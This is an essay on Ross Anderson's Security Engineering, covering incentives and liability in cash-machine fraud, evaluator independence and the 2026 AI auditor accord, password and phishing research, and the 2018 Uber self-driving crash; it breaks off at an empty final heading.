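# Ross Anderson's Security Engineering on psychology and incentives, and human oversight of AI

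## Anderson's book and the case of cash-machine fraud

Ross Anderson (1956–2024) was professor of security engineering at the University of Cambridge and wrote *Security Engineering*, a standard textbook on building systems that keep working when people attack or misuse them. Anderson (2020) says in the book that his first proper job was in avionics, and that he then worked in banking through the 1980s, moved to academia in 1992, and served on the side as an expert witness in disputes over systems that had gone wrong. He earned his doctorate at Cambridge under the computer scientist Roger Needham (Yost, 2015, *An Interview with Ross Anderson*). The book's argument about incentives grew out of his years with the banks.

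Anderson argues that systems often fail because the people who could protect them have little reason to, or because ordinary people cannot use the protection safely. This is relevant to human oversight, in which a person watches, approves or can stop what an automated system does. Anderson wrote about bank customers, password users and drivers. The book does not discuss approval requests from AI agents (language models that run commands or edit files as well as write text), so any lesson about those requests is an inference from Anderson's cases or comes from other authors.

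### Three editions and a framework

The book's three editions appeared in 2001, 2008 and 2020. While writing the first, Anderson noticed that when he turned his experience of a field into a narrative, "the backbone of the story was often the incentives" of the people involved. The 2001 edition has no chapter on economics, but Anderson made the economic argument in a separate paper that year, helped start the Workshop on the Economics of Information Security in 2002, and gave economics its own chapter in the 2008 edition.

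The book was slower to cover the users of these systems. In 2001 they got a chapter called "Passwords", which Anderson's preface described as the part on the human-computer interface. By 2008 Anderson had decided that this was too thin, and the second edition has a chapter called "Usability and Psychology". In 2020 the title became "Psychology and Usability". The new order fits the contents, since the 2020 chapter opens with nearly twenty pages of research on how people misjudge risk, obey authority and fall for deception, and only then gets to scams and passwords.

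For judging any particular system, Anderson offers a framework with four parts:

- Incentives are the motives that people have to guard and maintain the system properly, and that attackers have to defeat it.
- Policy is what the system is supposed to achieve.
- Mechanism is the machinery that carries out the policy, such as ciphers, access controls and tamper-resistant hardware.
- Assurance is how far anyone can rely on each mechanism, and on the mechanisms together.

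The policy for a cash machine is that only the account holder can take money out of the account. The mechanism is a card, a secret number (the PIN) and some cryptography. When a bank tells a customer that its system is secure, it is making a claim about assurance, and whether to believe that claim depends a good deal on the bank's incentives.

### Who had to prove what

A cash machine checks the card and the PIN, pays out and writes a record without anyone at the bank watching. The human check comes later, if a customer reads her statement and says that a withdrawal was not hers. The outcome then depends on who bears the burden of proof.

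In the United States, banks bore the loss from disputed cash-machine withdrawals. *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, Anderson's 1993 paper, traces this to a case in which the court believed a customer who said she had not made a withdrawal over the bank's experts. Federal rules then required banks to refund disputed withdrawals unless they could prove that the customer was cheating. Some customers did cheat, but this cost the average American bank only an estimated $15,000 a year.

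Anderson wrote in his 2001 economics paper, *Why Information Security is Hard*, that customers in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands bore the burden of proof in disputes over cash-machine withdrawals. This burden came as much from how banks handled complaints as from formal law. To win, a customer had to show that the bank's software or staff had failed, but the bank controlled the logs, the machines and the staff. The Independent's *Lax banks blamed for vanishing cash* described the banks' usual reply at the time, which was that the computer system was highly secure, so the customer, or more often the customer's spouse, was at fault. When some people kept complaining, banks took them to court for deception.

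The systems were not highly secure. *Why Cryptosystems Still Fail* (Anderson, 2015) looks back on a case in which 2,000 people sued 13 banks for £2 million in refunds. Anderson, an expert witness in the case, lists some of the banks' design choices, including two that allowed theft without any skill in codebreaking. One was to write the encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip without tying it to the account number. A thief could then put a stranger's account number on his own card and empty the stranger's account with his own PIN. The other was to print the full account number on receipts, so anyone who watched a customer type a PIN and then picked up the discarded receipt had the information needed to forge a card.

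### Why the protected banks took less care

Anderson reports that the American banks spent less on security than the European ones and suffered much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively. The 2001 paper has no totals for either side, so the size of the gap is unknown. The lower spending is surprising because a bank that pays for fraud, as the American banks did, has more reason to spend on security than a bank that can pass the loss to its customers. Suppose that a fix costs £100,000 a year and prevents £300,000 of fraud. A bank that bears the whole loss will buy it. A bank that can push four-fifths of the loss onto customers will not, because it would save only £60,000.

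*The Economics of Information Security*, a 2006 survey by Anderson and the economist and computer scientist Tyler Moore, explains the puzzle as a case of moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else bears the loss. The textbook example is a driver who grows reckless once insured. British bank staff knew that nobody would take customers' complaints seriously, so they became "lazy and careless", and a great deal of fraud followed. On this account, the carelessness did not save money for long, because each complaint was a free report of a possible hole in the system, and a bank that sent every complainant away learned nothing from them until many thieves had found the hole. Anderson writes that epidemics of fraud eventually ended the complacency.

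The evidence is better than a comparison of two countries, because it covers four, and the three that put the burden on customers all had the same trouble. But banks in these countries differed in other ways too, and an expert witness mostly sees the cases that have gone badly. Anderson and Moore were careful about the cause, writing in 2006 that it "appears to have been" moral hazard and softening this to "may have been" in *Information Security Economics* in 2008.

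Anderson had given another reason years earlier why a bank might spend heavily and badly. In *Liability and Computer Security* (1994), he argued that many security systems are at least as much about shedding liability as about reducing risk. Banks use them to move losses to customers, companies to move losses to insurers or the taxpayer, and departments to move blame to one another. This is usually called liability dumping, which means arranging for someone else to bear the loss when a safeguard fails. A system bought for that purpose has to look secure in a dispute, which is not quite the same as stopping thieves. Some of the British money may have gone to such systems, though this is an inference.

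This habit continued after the early cash machines. The 2008 survey cites work by the lawyer Nicholas Bohm and colleagues on how many banks used online banking to shift risks to customers that the banks had carried with cheques. Bank advice on phishing, the use of false messages to steal passwords, also raises the suspicion that banks are shifting risk to customers.

Anderson's general rule is that trouble is likely when Alice guards a system and Bob bears the loss if it fails. The 2001 paper puts this more formally, referring to the party "in a position to protect a system" and the party that would suffer, and applies it well beyond banking. Laws on digital signatures, for instance, moved the risk of a forgery from the bank that had built the system and relied on the signature to the person who had supposedly signed.

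### Why buyers do not pay for security, and who marks the exam

In the 2001 paper, Anderson uses a famous model by the economist George Akerlof to explain why people don't shop for better security even when bad security costs them money. A town has 200 used cars for sale. Half are good and worth $3,000 each, and half are "lemons" worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which are which. A buyer who thinks the odds are even will offer the average, $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only lemons come to market. Buyers notice, and the price drops to $1,000. The good cars go unsold, even though some people would have paid $3,000 for a car they could tell was good.

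Security software has the same problem. A used-car dealer at least knows the car, but Anderson and Moore point out that a software vendor often does not know how secure its own product is. The buyer has no reason to pay extra for a claim that nobody can check, and the vendor has little reason to spend money on making it true.

The standard remedy is an independent evaluation, which again raises the question of who pays. Under the Orange Book, an American government standard for computer security, the government evaluated products that it would itself rely on. ITSEC, the European scheme that came next, had the vendor pay, and the international Common Criteria kept that rule. Anderson calls this "the critical perverse incentive". A vendor who may choose among evaluators will look for the one who asks the fewest questions, charges the least or finishes soonest, which gives evaluators who want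 more work a reason to oblige. The scheme's designers anticipated this and licensed the evaluation firms, so that the threat of losing the licence would offset the commercial pressure. Anderson had worked on about half a dozen disputed evaluations and found the approach satisfactory in none of them. He thought the lack of real sanctions for bad evaluators was probably part of the reason.

Half a dozen disputes are a small sample, and disputed evaluations are the most likely to be bad. Anderson and Moore report stronger evidence from the researcher Benjamin Edelman, who found that about 3% of websites were malicious, compared with about 8% of those with a certificate from one large vendor. Edelman attributed this to dubious firms being keener to buy certificates. That is different from an evaluator going easy on a client, but a strict evaluator would have turned those firms away.

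### The outside auditors of AI companies

Six AI companies will soon face the same question. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a White House accord on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: controls that monitor the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives all the reports. The accord creates no new legal requirements. On December 3 the companies agreed on dates. Each is to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by December 31, in the White House's words, quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post.

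The companies are to "hire" their auditors, which on a plain reading means that each chooses and pays its own, as a vendor does under the Common Criteria. The White House statement sets no rule on selection or fees, however, so the companies could still agree on something else. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no binding deadline. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may audit, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's firm sells such audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the gap is real. No one has announced a licence that a lenient auditor could lose, so on that point the plan is even weaker than the Common Criteria were.

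One proposal for filling the gap, the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026), asks that AI companies not own or govern their evaluators or have other significant business with them, and that no payment depend on the findings. Anderson's argument suggests that these conditions are necessary but not sufficient, because an auditor on a flat fee with no other ties to the client would still like to be hired again next year. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, makes a similar criticism of the Forum's longer guidelines, arguing that they miss recent employment and pending job offers and cannot deal with an evaluator's hope of future access to the models. The board committee might help if it picked the auditor and read the reports without management present. It is not yet known whether any of the six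 will work that way.

### Can liability go to the wrong place?

All this implies that the party that guards the system should pay for its failures. The main objection is that liability can fall on someone who cannot afford it, and can then drive useful products off the market. Anderson and Moore discuss this problem in software, where many writers want vendors to pay for the harm that flaws in their programs cause. But one flaw in a widely used program can hurt millions of customers on the same day, and insurers dislike risks that produce many claims at once. Anderson and Moore concede that if the law put these losses on vendors, Microsoft probably could not buy insurance. A small firm would be even worse off.

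They reply that the present arrangement is also far from the best one for society, since vendors have shifted most of the risk to users, who can do even less about it. They rely on the old legal principle that liability belongs with the party that can best manage the risk. In a disputed cash withdrawal, that party is plainly the bank, which designs the machine and holds the records. For software the answer is less clear. A customer who never installs updates has some control over the risk too, so the principle doesn't support putting every loss on the maker.

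Disputes over cash-machine withdrawals continued in Britain after chip cards replaced magnetic-strip cards. In *Chip and PIN on Trial*, Anderson wrote about Alain Job, who sued the Halifax over withdrawals he denied making. The bank had refused him a refund with what Anderson called "the usual claim that its systems were secure". The court found for the bank in 2009.

A more direct test began in October 2024, when Britain's Payment Systems Regulator started requiring banks to refund most customers whom a fraudster tricks into sending a bank transfer, up to £85,000 a claim. The sending and receiving banks must split the cost equally. The receiving bank pays because it gave the fraudster an account. The trade body UK Finance counted about 8% fewer of these frauds in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, but about 12% more money lost. The figures are weak evidence either way, because many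 banks were already refunding victims under a voluntary code, no comparable group of British customers is outside the rule, and fraudsters change their methods from year to year. Such frauds also differ from the phantom withdrawals of the 1990s in a way that matters for the theory, because the customer makes the payment herself. The bank can delay the payment, question it or warn her, but it does not control the whole transaction as it did with its own cash machines.

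## Passwords and phishing: what the psychology chapter found

A fraudster who talks a customer into making a payment doesn't need to break the bank's encryption. In *Psychology and Usability*, a chapter of the 2020 edition, Anderson calls deception "the principal mechanism used to defeat online security". He mostly recommends changing the system, because attackers exploit ordinary mistakes and he doubts that instruction can remove them.

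### Three kinds of error

Anderson borrows a classification of mistakes from engineers who study accidents.

A slip is a practised action that goes wrong. For example, someone who means to stop at the supermarket takes the usual road home instead. Computer users slip when they click "OK" on a dangerous pop-up because they have clicked it on hundreds of harmless ones to get their work done. Anderson's remedy is to make a dangerous action, such as installing software, need quite different steps from a routine one. The order of steps also matters, as more people leave their cards in cash machines that pay out before returning the card.

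People also follow the wrong rule, especially when they have too much information. The part of a web address that identifies its owner comes near the end of the site's name, but most people look for a name they know. An address that begins with "citibank" therefore looks safe to them, even if a thief owns the site.

A misconception is a deeper error, in which the person does not understand the problem. Anderson's example is PGP, a program for encrypting email. In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (1999), Whitten and Tygar gave people 90 minutes to sign and encrypt a message with PGP, and most of them failed. Three of the twelve participants accidentally emailed the secret unencrypted, according to results that the blogger Paul Frazee quotes. Two noticed at once, but the third seemed to believe that PGP had encrypted the message automatically.

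That participant had a wrong mental model, or working idea of how a system behaves. Anderson's *Psychology and Security Resource Page*, an annotated reading list, attributes many failures to designers and users having different mental models. It includes Rick Wash's research on home computer users, some of whom pictured hackers as professionals who only go after big targets. Someone who believes that will ignore advice about hackers, however clearly a bank words it.

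Anderson also uses the psychologist James Gibson's idea of an affordance, an action that an object invites or makes easy. A seat invites sitting. An email program that turns every web address into a link invites clicking and, over the years, trains people to click. Affordances can also mislead, as when an animal mistakes the cover of a pit for solid ground.

Safety engineers also deal with user error, but the errors they study mostly happen by chance, whereas security engineers face attackers who try to cause them. Attackers pick errors with predictable effects, look for places where users' mental models differ from the real system, and tell one another what worked. A mistake too rare to worry a safety engineer may therefore still be a serious security problem, because an attacker can repeatedly set up the conditions for it.

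### Deception over the telephone

Many of the tricks attackers use are older than computers. Frank Stajano and Paul Wilson listed the principles behind scams after Wilson staged several hundred scams for a television series. Three of the principles are distraction, obedience to people who seem to have authority, and time pressure, which makes people act before they think. In 2007 auditors telephoned 102 employees of the American tax service, asked for their user names and told them to change their passwords to one the auditors supplied. Sixty-two did so, even though auditors had run similar tests in 2001 and 2004.

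Anderson thinks some training is useful, and he describes a British case that went better. Private detectives used to trace people by ringing the health service and pretending to work there. In 1996 colleagues of Anderson trained the staff of one health authority to spot and report such calls, and the staff detected about 30 a week. At that rate the whole country would have had about 300,000 a year. The authority adopted a call-back rule, under which staff would discuss records by telephone only after ringing a number from the health service's own directory. The rule works even when the caller is convincing, because staff don't have to judge the voice. Anderson adds that staff have to know the reasons for such a rule, and that staff kept to this one once they had caught a few impostors and talked about it.

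### What happened when students got advice

While writing the first edition, Anderson looked for a sound experiment on whether advice improves people's passwords and could not find one. He and three colleagues therefore ran their own, which Yan, Blackwell and colleagues (2000) report in *The memorability and security of passwords*. They gave different instructions to three groups of about 100 first-year science students at Cambridge:

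- The control group got the usual advice, which was to use at least six characters, including one that was not a letter.
- The phrase group had to think of a sentence and build a password from it. "It's 12 noon and I am hungry" becomes "I'S12&IAH".
- The random group had to pick eight characters at random from a printed table, write them down, and destroy the note once they had memorised them.

The researchers then attacked the passwords with Crack, a program that tries dictionary words, names and common variations on them. It guessed about 30% of the passwords in the control group and about 10% in each of the others. The phrases were as hard to guess as the random passwords, which the researchers had expected to be the hardest. The number of resets did not differ significantly between the three groups, although the researchers had expected the random group to need the most. Students in the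 random group reported significantly more trouble remembering their passwords, while the phrase group reported no more than the control group.

Phrases therefore looked like the best choice for people who follow instructions, but perhaps a third of the students did not. Anderson concludes that when an army issues random passwords, the benefit comes from giving soldiers no choice, since phrases would be just as hard to guess.

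The students were volunteers at a selective university, and bank customers might well comply less. Kuo, Romanosky and Cranor also challenge the finding about phrases in *Human Selection of Mnemonic Phrase-based Passwords*, warning that passwords based on phrases may be no stronger against automated guessing than ordinary ones and could even be weaker. One plausible reason is that people choose famous phrases, which an attacker can also compile into a dictionary.

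### The rise and fall of forced password changes

Anderson first encountered compulsory monthly password changes in the 1980s. He noticed that people chose passwords like "julia03" for March and "julia04" for April, and reported this in the 2001 edition. Two years later Bill Burr of NIST, the American standards agency, wrote guidelines that recommended regular changes. The four biggest accounting firms adopted the idea and pressed it on the organisations they audited. Cambridge University's auditors demanded monthly changes three years running. They could offer no evidence for the policy and did not know that it came from NIST, and the university eventually replaced them.

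Researchers found that forcing users to change their passwords regularly did little good. Yinqian Zhang, Fabian Monrose and Mike Reiter studied a system with forced changes and could guess over 40% of passwords from the same users' earlier ones. NIST reversed its advice in 2017. Britain's GCHQ followed, and Microsoft announced in 2019 that it was dropping password expiry from Windows 10. The card companies' security standard still required a change every three months when Anderson was writing in 2020.

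The latest version, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), turns the advice into a prohibition. Organisations that follow it must not require periodic password changes, though they must force a change if there is evidence that someone has compromised the password. They must not demand mixtures of letters, digits and symbols either, because a user who would have chosen "password" predictably picks "Password1!". A password that is the only protection on an account must instead have at least 15 characters, and websites must let people use password managers.

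NIST took 14 years to withdraw the recommendation and another eight to ban the practice. Anderson does not say why auditors were so attached to it. They may have liked it because an auditor can check a password policy in a minute, while the client's staff do all the work of following it, which would fit the book's argument about incentives.

### Bank advice and the phishers' replies

No password rule does much against phishing, since a victim can hand over a 15-character password as easily as a short one. When phishing became a serious threat to online banking in the mid-2000s, banks tried to teach customers how to recognise a fake. Anderson describes how the phishers answered each lesson:

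| What banks told customers | What phishers did |
|---|---|
| Check the English | Found someone who wrote good English, or copied real bank emails and changed the links |
| Look for the lock symbol | Set up encryption on their own sites, or pasted in a picture of a lock |
| Look for the last four digits of your account number | Showed the first four, which are the same for every card of that type |
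| Click on images but not on web addresses | Disguised links to harmful programs as images |
| Hover the mouse over a link to see where it goes | Hid part of the address, or made it too long to read |

Each lesson gave customers a rule without properly explaining the reason for it, so a phisher only had to satisfy the rule. The advice also grew more complicated with every round, which confused more customers and helped the phishers.

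Anderson thought the advice was partly an honest attempt to reduce fraud and partly liability dumping, because a bank could blame the loss on a customer who had failed to follow it. He cites no document in which a bank admits this, but he shows that banks broke their own rules. They sent out marketing emails full of links, and Citibank, which told customers to report any email asking for a PIN, sent its Australian customers an email asking for theirs. In 2005 the Halifax emailed the mother of one of Anderson's students. The bank's security department told her the message was a phish, but the student then discovered that it was genuine. Poor communication between marketing and security departments could equally explain all this. The motive hardly matters to a customer who has lost money, because the bank can use the advice against her either way.

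### From warnings to blocking

Web browsers can recognise many malicious sites and warn people before they visit. Anderson and colleagues found that people gave little attention to a vague warning that a site "may harm your computer", and more to a specific one, such as a warning that the site would try to steal their bank details. Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues at Google then tested other changes. Simpler text helped, as did making the safe choice attractive and prominent, but pictures of faces did not. Together, such improvements raised compliance from about 35% to about 50%.

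That is a large gain for a change of wording and layout, but half the people still went ahead. Anderson concludes that anyone who wants to stop the great majority must block the site, in the browser or at the organisation's firewall.

Blocking has drawbacks that he mentions only in passing. Most browser alerts about faulty security certificates are false alarms, so a browser that blocked all those sites would mostly block legitimate ones. Filters also miss some harmful emails. HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025) reports that UC San Diego Health, a hospital system, receives about 30 million emails a month and blocks half of them. If the filter missed only one harmful email in a thousand, about 15,000 a month could still reach the staff.

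A better-designed login can protect people who click on a phishing link. NIST calls a login phishing-resistant if it keeps secrets from an impostor "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant", the person logging in. In one common design, the user's phone or security key creates a separate cryptographic key for each website and uses it only at that site's true address, so a convincing fake at another address gets nothing it can use. A code that the user types in is not phishing-resistant, because the fake site can pass it on to the real one.

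NIST has also stopped accepting a method in which people compare a number on their phone with one on their computer and press "approve". Some people approved without comparing, and attackers learned to send repeated requests until the victim approved one to stop the requests. Users must now transfer a code from one device to the other. This is close to Anderson's remedy for slips, because users can no longer finish the task with a habitual tap.

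### The compliance budget and safe defaults

Even good security rules take up employees' time. Anderson cites research showing that employees have a compliance budget, meaning that they will spend only so many hours a year on security tasks that do not help them do their jobs. If an employee will give five hours, a password change that takes ten minutes a month uses two of them, leaving less time to check an odd request to pay a supplier. Once the budget is gone, people break rules to get their work done. Anderson advises managers to find out how large the budget is and use it carefully. If staff must not reveal certain information, building a system that prevents them from doing so is safer than relying on a rule.

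A safe default, a setting that protects people who do nothing, uses almost none of this budget. Most employees stay in a pension scheme if the employer enrols them automatically, but most never join if they have to sign up. People also put off software updates, because the nuisance is immediate and the benefit is uncertain. Reminders cut the share who ignored updates from about 90% to about 34%, but Anderson prefers updates so painless that the maker can install them more or less automatically.

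Defaults also raise the question of incentives, since whoever sets them may not act in the user's interest. Anderson gives the example of Facebook, where the default was fairly open sharing. He writes that when enough people had learned to tighten their settings, the company changed the system so that they had to opt out again.

### A large test of phishing training

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025), published five years after the chapter, tested the kind of instruction that Anderson distrusted. UC San Diego Health randomly assigned 19,789 employees to five groups and sent them simulated phishing emails over eight months of 2023. Members of the control group who clicked on the link saw only an error page. Those in the other four groups who clicked saw training material, which was either a page to read or an interactive exercise,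 and either general or about the email that had just fooled them.

The trained groups clicked less often than the control group, but by only 1.7 percentage points on average. The wording of the email mattered far more. A fake notice about an Outlook password fooled 1.8% of recipients, while one about holiday policy fooled 30.8%. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once. The hospital also required security training every year, and employees who had just completed it did no better than those who had done it long before.

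Part of the explanation is that few people read the material. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive exercise later had 19% lower odds of clicking than those who left theirs unfinished. They may have been more careful to begin with, but people who finished the reading-only version showed no such advantage. Each additional reading-only session they completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking. The cause is uncertain here too, because only people who keep getting fooled can complete several sessions.

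The study covers one organisation and counts clicks, not stolen passwords. The error page may also have taught the control group something, which would make the training look weaker than it was. But other workplace experiments also found little or no benefit from training. Ho and colleagues cite a 15-month study of 14,000 employees at another company, in which those who received training did worse than those who did not. The same team's later experiment, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024), covered 4,554 employees and found a small benefit. A bare warning about the consequences of failing future tests worked just as well, so the benefit may come mostly from the reminder.

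Some results are more positive. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), which reviews earlier work, describes a 2017 field experiment on 355 university students and staff. Those trained in mindfulness techniques were less likely to fall for phishing than those trained in rules or not trained at all. Although the study is much smaller than the others, its result fits Anderson's complaint about rules. Together, the experiments support his low opinion of the training employers usually provide, but they do not show that people cannot learn. None of them compared training with blocking, his preferred remedy, so that remedy needs separate evidence.

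### Does self-control run out?

One claim in the chapter rests on a theory that has done poorly in large replications. Anderson writes that self-control is "liable to fatigue", so that doing some mental arithmetic makes people more likely to choose chocolate over an apple. He infers that a bank with a busy website probably makes its customers easier to phish. The idea that self-control runs down with use was popular in psychology for years. But in 2016 Martin Hagger and colleagues reported that 23 laboratories had run the same experiment on more than 2,000 people, with an average effect close to zero. In 2021 Kathleen Vohs and colleagues found a similarly tiny effect across 36 laboratories.

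Those experiments tested whether effort on one task weakens self-control on the next. People may still choose badly while they are busy with something else, and that alone would make a cluttered banking site risky. Most of the chapter's advice does not depend on the effect the experiments tested. The effect matters more for explaining approval fatigue, the decline in attention when a person must approve many similar requests. Habit or annoyance could cause that decline without any loss of willpower, in which case sending fewer requests would help more than a rest break.

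## The 2018 Uber crash: a person supervising a machine

Unlike someone who approves requests, the safety driver of a self-driving test car may have nothing to do for hours and then only a few seconds to prevent a death. In *New Directions?*, a later chapter of the 2020 edition, Anderson uses the death of Elaine Herzberg to argue that nobody should expect a person to do this job well. A self-driving Uber hit Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of March 18, 2018, as she pushed a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk.

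Anderson covers the crash in a paragraph. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB's findings differ from Anderson's account on a few points.

### Why the car did not stop

Uber had fitted a Volvo SUV with its own driving software, cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away, but the software kept reclassifying her.

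| Seconds before impact | Classification | What the software predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, changing several times | Standing still, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around it |
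| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, too late to steer around; held off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually |

Each time the software reclassified the object, it discarded the record of where the object had been. That record might have allowed it to detect that Herzberg was walking across the road. Without it, the software predicted that an unknown object would stay put and that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. Anderson writes that the software "flapped" between identifying her as a pedestrian and as something else, but the NTSB found that it never identified her as a pedestrian.

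Anderson also writes that Uber had turned off automatic emergency braking "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior", which he takes to mean that the false alarms were annoying. Those words match the board's early findings, as summarised in Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*. The final report describes two separate decisions. Uber disabled Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Uber also made its own software wait one second before braking hard, because it was worried about false alarms. The driver was supposed to take over during that second, but the car gave her no warning that it had begun. If hard braking could no longer prevent a crash after that second, the software sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently, rather than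 braking hard to reduce the impact. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit Herzberg.

Volvo later simulated the crash with its own automatic braking switched on. The car missed the pedestrian in 17 of 20 versions and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in the result, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got similar results on a track with a dummy. After the crash, Uber resolved the technical conflict by changing its radar frequency, and left Volvo's braking on.

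### What the driver and her employer did

The driver's video streaming account was playing a television show for the whole trip. A camera inside the car showed her looking down, towards where she had put her phone, for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact, looked up with about one second left, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. She told investigators she had been using the tablet on which drivers logged events, but its data showed no activity. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start braking and avoid the crash.

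The board named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to log events. It then simplified the logging and gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Supervisors could have used the cameras inside the cars to see who was using a phone, but they rarely looked at the recordings. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this driver's recordings. She had completed the route 73 times and won a performance award.

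Uber caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. Managers usually checked the video only after someone reported a problem, so the true number was probably higher. With 18 drivers caught, Uber might also have suspected that the job itself was the problem. According to the NTSB, research consistently finds that people are "very poor" at watching an automated system for failures, and they get worse as failures get rarer. The board calls this automation complacency. When Uber resumed testing, it put a second person back in each car, limited the speed to 25 mph, and installed a camera system that sends an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds.

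### Eight seconds to take over

According to Anderson, when an alarm sounds, a person must react to it, read the display, scan her surroundings and work out what is happening. She must then get used to the optical flow, the way the scene streams past a moving driver, before she can take effective control. An airline crew needs about eight seconds to regain control properly after an autopilot fails, and Anderson does not expect a safety driver to do much better.

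At 44 mph, a car travels more than 500 feet in eight seconds. The Uber's sensors first detected Herzberg at 350 feet, so even an immediate alarm would have come too late for a driver who needed the full eight seconds. The NTSB's estimate of two to four seconds applies to a driver who was already watching the road and could skip most of Anderson's steps. Uber's arrangement therefore worked only if the driver never stopped watching. The figure of eight seconds is a rough guide, since hitting a brake pedal is simpler than recovering an airliner, but an alarm 0.2 seconds before impact is useless on any estimate.

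Anderson explains the crash using the Society of Automotive Engineers' levels of automation. At Level 2, the software steers and controls the speed, while the driver watches the road and must be ready to take over at any moment. At Level 3, the software also monitors the road, and the driver takes over only if it can't handle a situation. Anderson suggests that the Uber was operating at Level 2 while its driver behaved as if it were at Level 3. The NTSB says the system was intended to reach Level 4, at which a car can drive itself in some conditions and, if it can't handle a situation, stops safely without relying on a person. These descriptions are compatible because Uber was trying to build a Level 4 car, and in the meantime its drivers had a Level 2 job in a car that rarely seemed to need their intervention.

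Level 4 often assumes a backup driver in a control centre who oversees several dozen cars, and Anderson expected this driver to understand a hazard more slowly than a safety driver in the car would. Someone at a screen doesn't feel the car's movements, can't use peripheral vision and isn't immersed in the optical flow. This is a strong objection if the backup driver has to prevent crashes, but it matters much less if the car has already pulled over and needs advice on how to get past a parked lorry.

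### Risk, affordances and marketing

Car owners who use driver assistance also supervise a machine. Drivers who fall asleep cause about 20% of accidents in Britain, so Anderson thought a system that keeps a car in its lane and brakes for obstacles ought to save lives. He asked why this was not happening.

It was unclear whether driver assistance had failed. In the chapter *Assurance and Sustainability* (2020), Anderson describes a dispute over Tesla's Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Tesla claimed that airbag deployments fell by 40% after drivers got the feature. An insurance forensics company sued the American road safety regulator for the raw figures, and concluded that Tesla's analysis had used only 13% of the data and that deployments had risen by 57%. Anderson does not settle the dispute, saying only that he suspects at least three factors were involved.

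The risk thermostat is John Adams's idea that people who feel safer take more risks. Anderson's example is compulsory seat belts, which he writes made people drive faster and merely moved casualties from people in cars to pedestrians and cyclists. The evidence does not support so strong a claim. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared seat-belt use with road deaths across the United States. They found that greater use reduced total deaths, although by less than the regulator had estimated, and found no significant evidence that belts made people drive more carelessly. Some drivers may still respond to a safety device by taking more risks, but the seat belt is a poor example of a device whose benefit is lost that way.

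Anderson's second suspected cause is the affordances of driver assistance, since people tend to relax when a system makes driving easier. He also blames marketing. Tesla called its system Autopilot, which misled drivers into thinking they could watch television or nap. Airline pilots can't do that with their autopilots either, but most people don't know this.

The Uber driver stopped watching a car that had been driving itself without trouble for 19 minutes. This is closer to Anderson's point about affordances than to the risk thermostat, since she did not choose to drive faster. Marketing also explains little about the crash. She had completed a three-week training programme that covered the system's limits, and the NTSB ruled out lack of knowledge as a factor.

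### Who took the blame

Anderson predicted "liability games" over automated cars. Carmakers try to blame drivers for crashes, so that each case depends on which driver was negligent. If a computer was driving, it becomes a product liability case and the manufacturer has to pay. Anderson does not spell this out, but it follows that a manufacturer can gain from keeping a person officially in charge, even if that person has little chance of preventing a crash. The manufacturers also hold the crash data, much as British banks held the cash-machine logs, and Anderson writes that getting the data takes "vigorous litigation".

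Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor announced that there was no basis for holding the company criminally liable. Prosecutors charged the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide in 2020 and she pleaded not guilty, according to DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020). The charge carried at least a year in prison. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, as reported in Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). ABC15's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty* adds that the offence would become a misdemeanor if she completed the probation.

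Anderson's forecast was about manufacturers and damages, so this criminal case against an employee does not quite match it. Vasquez had also neglected the one task that everyone's safety depended on. But Uber, unlike her, could have turned on Volvo's braking, brought back the second driver and checked the recordings, and it did some version of each after the crash.

### Cars with nobody at the wheel

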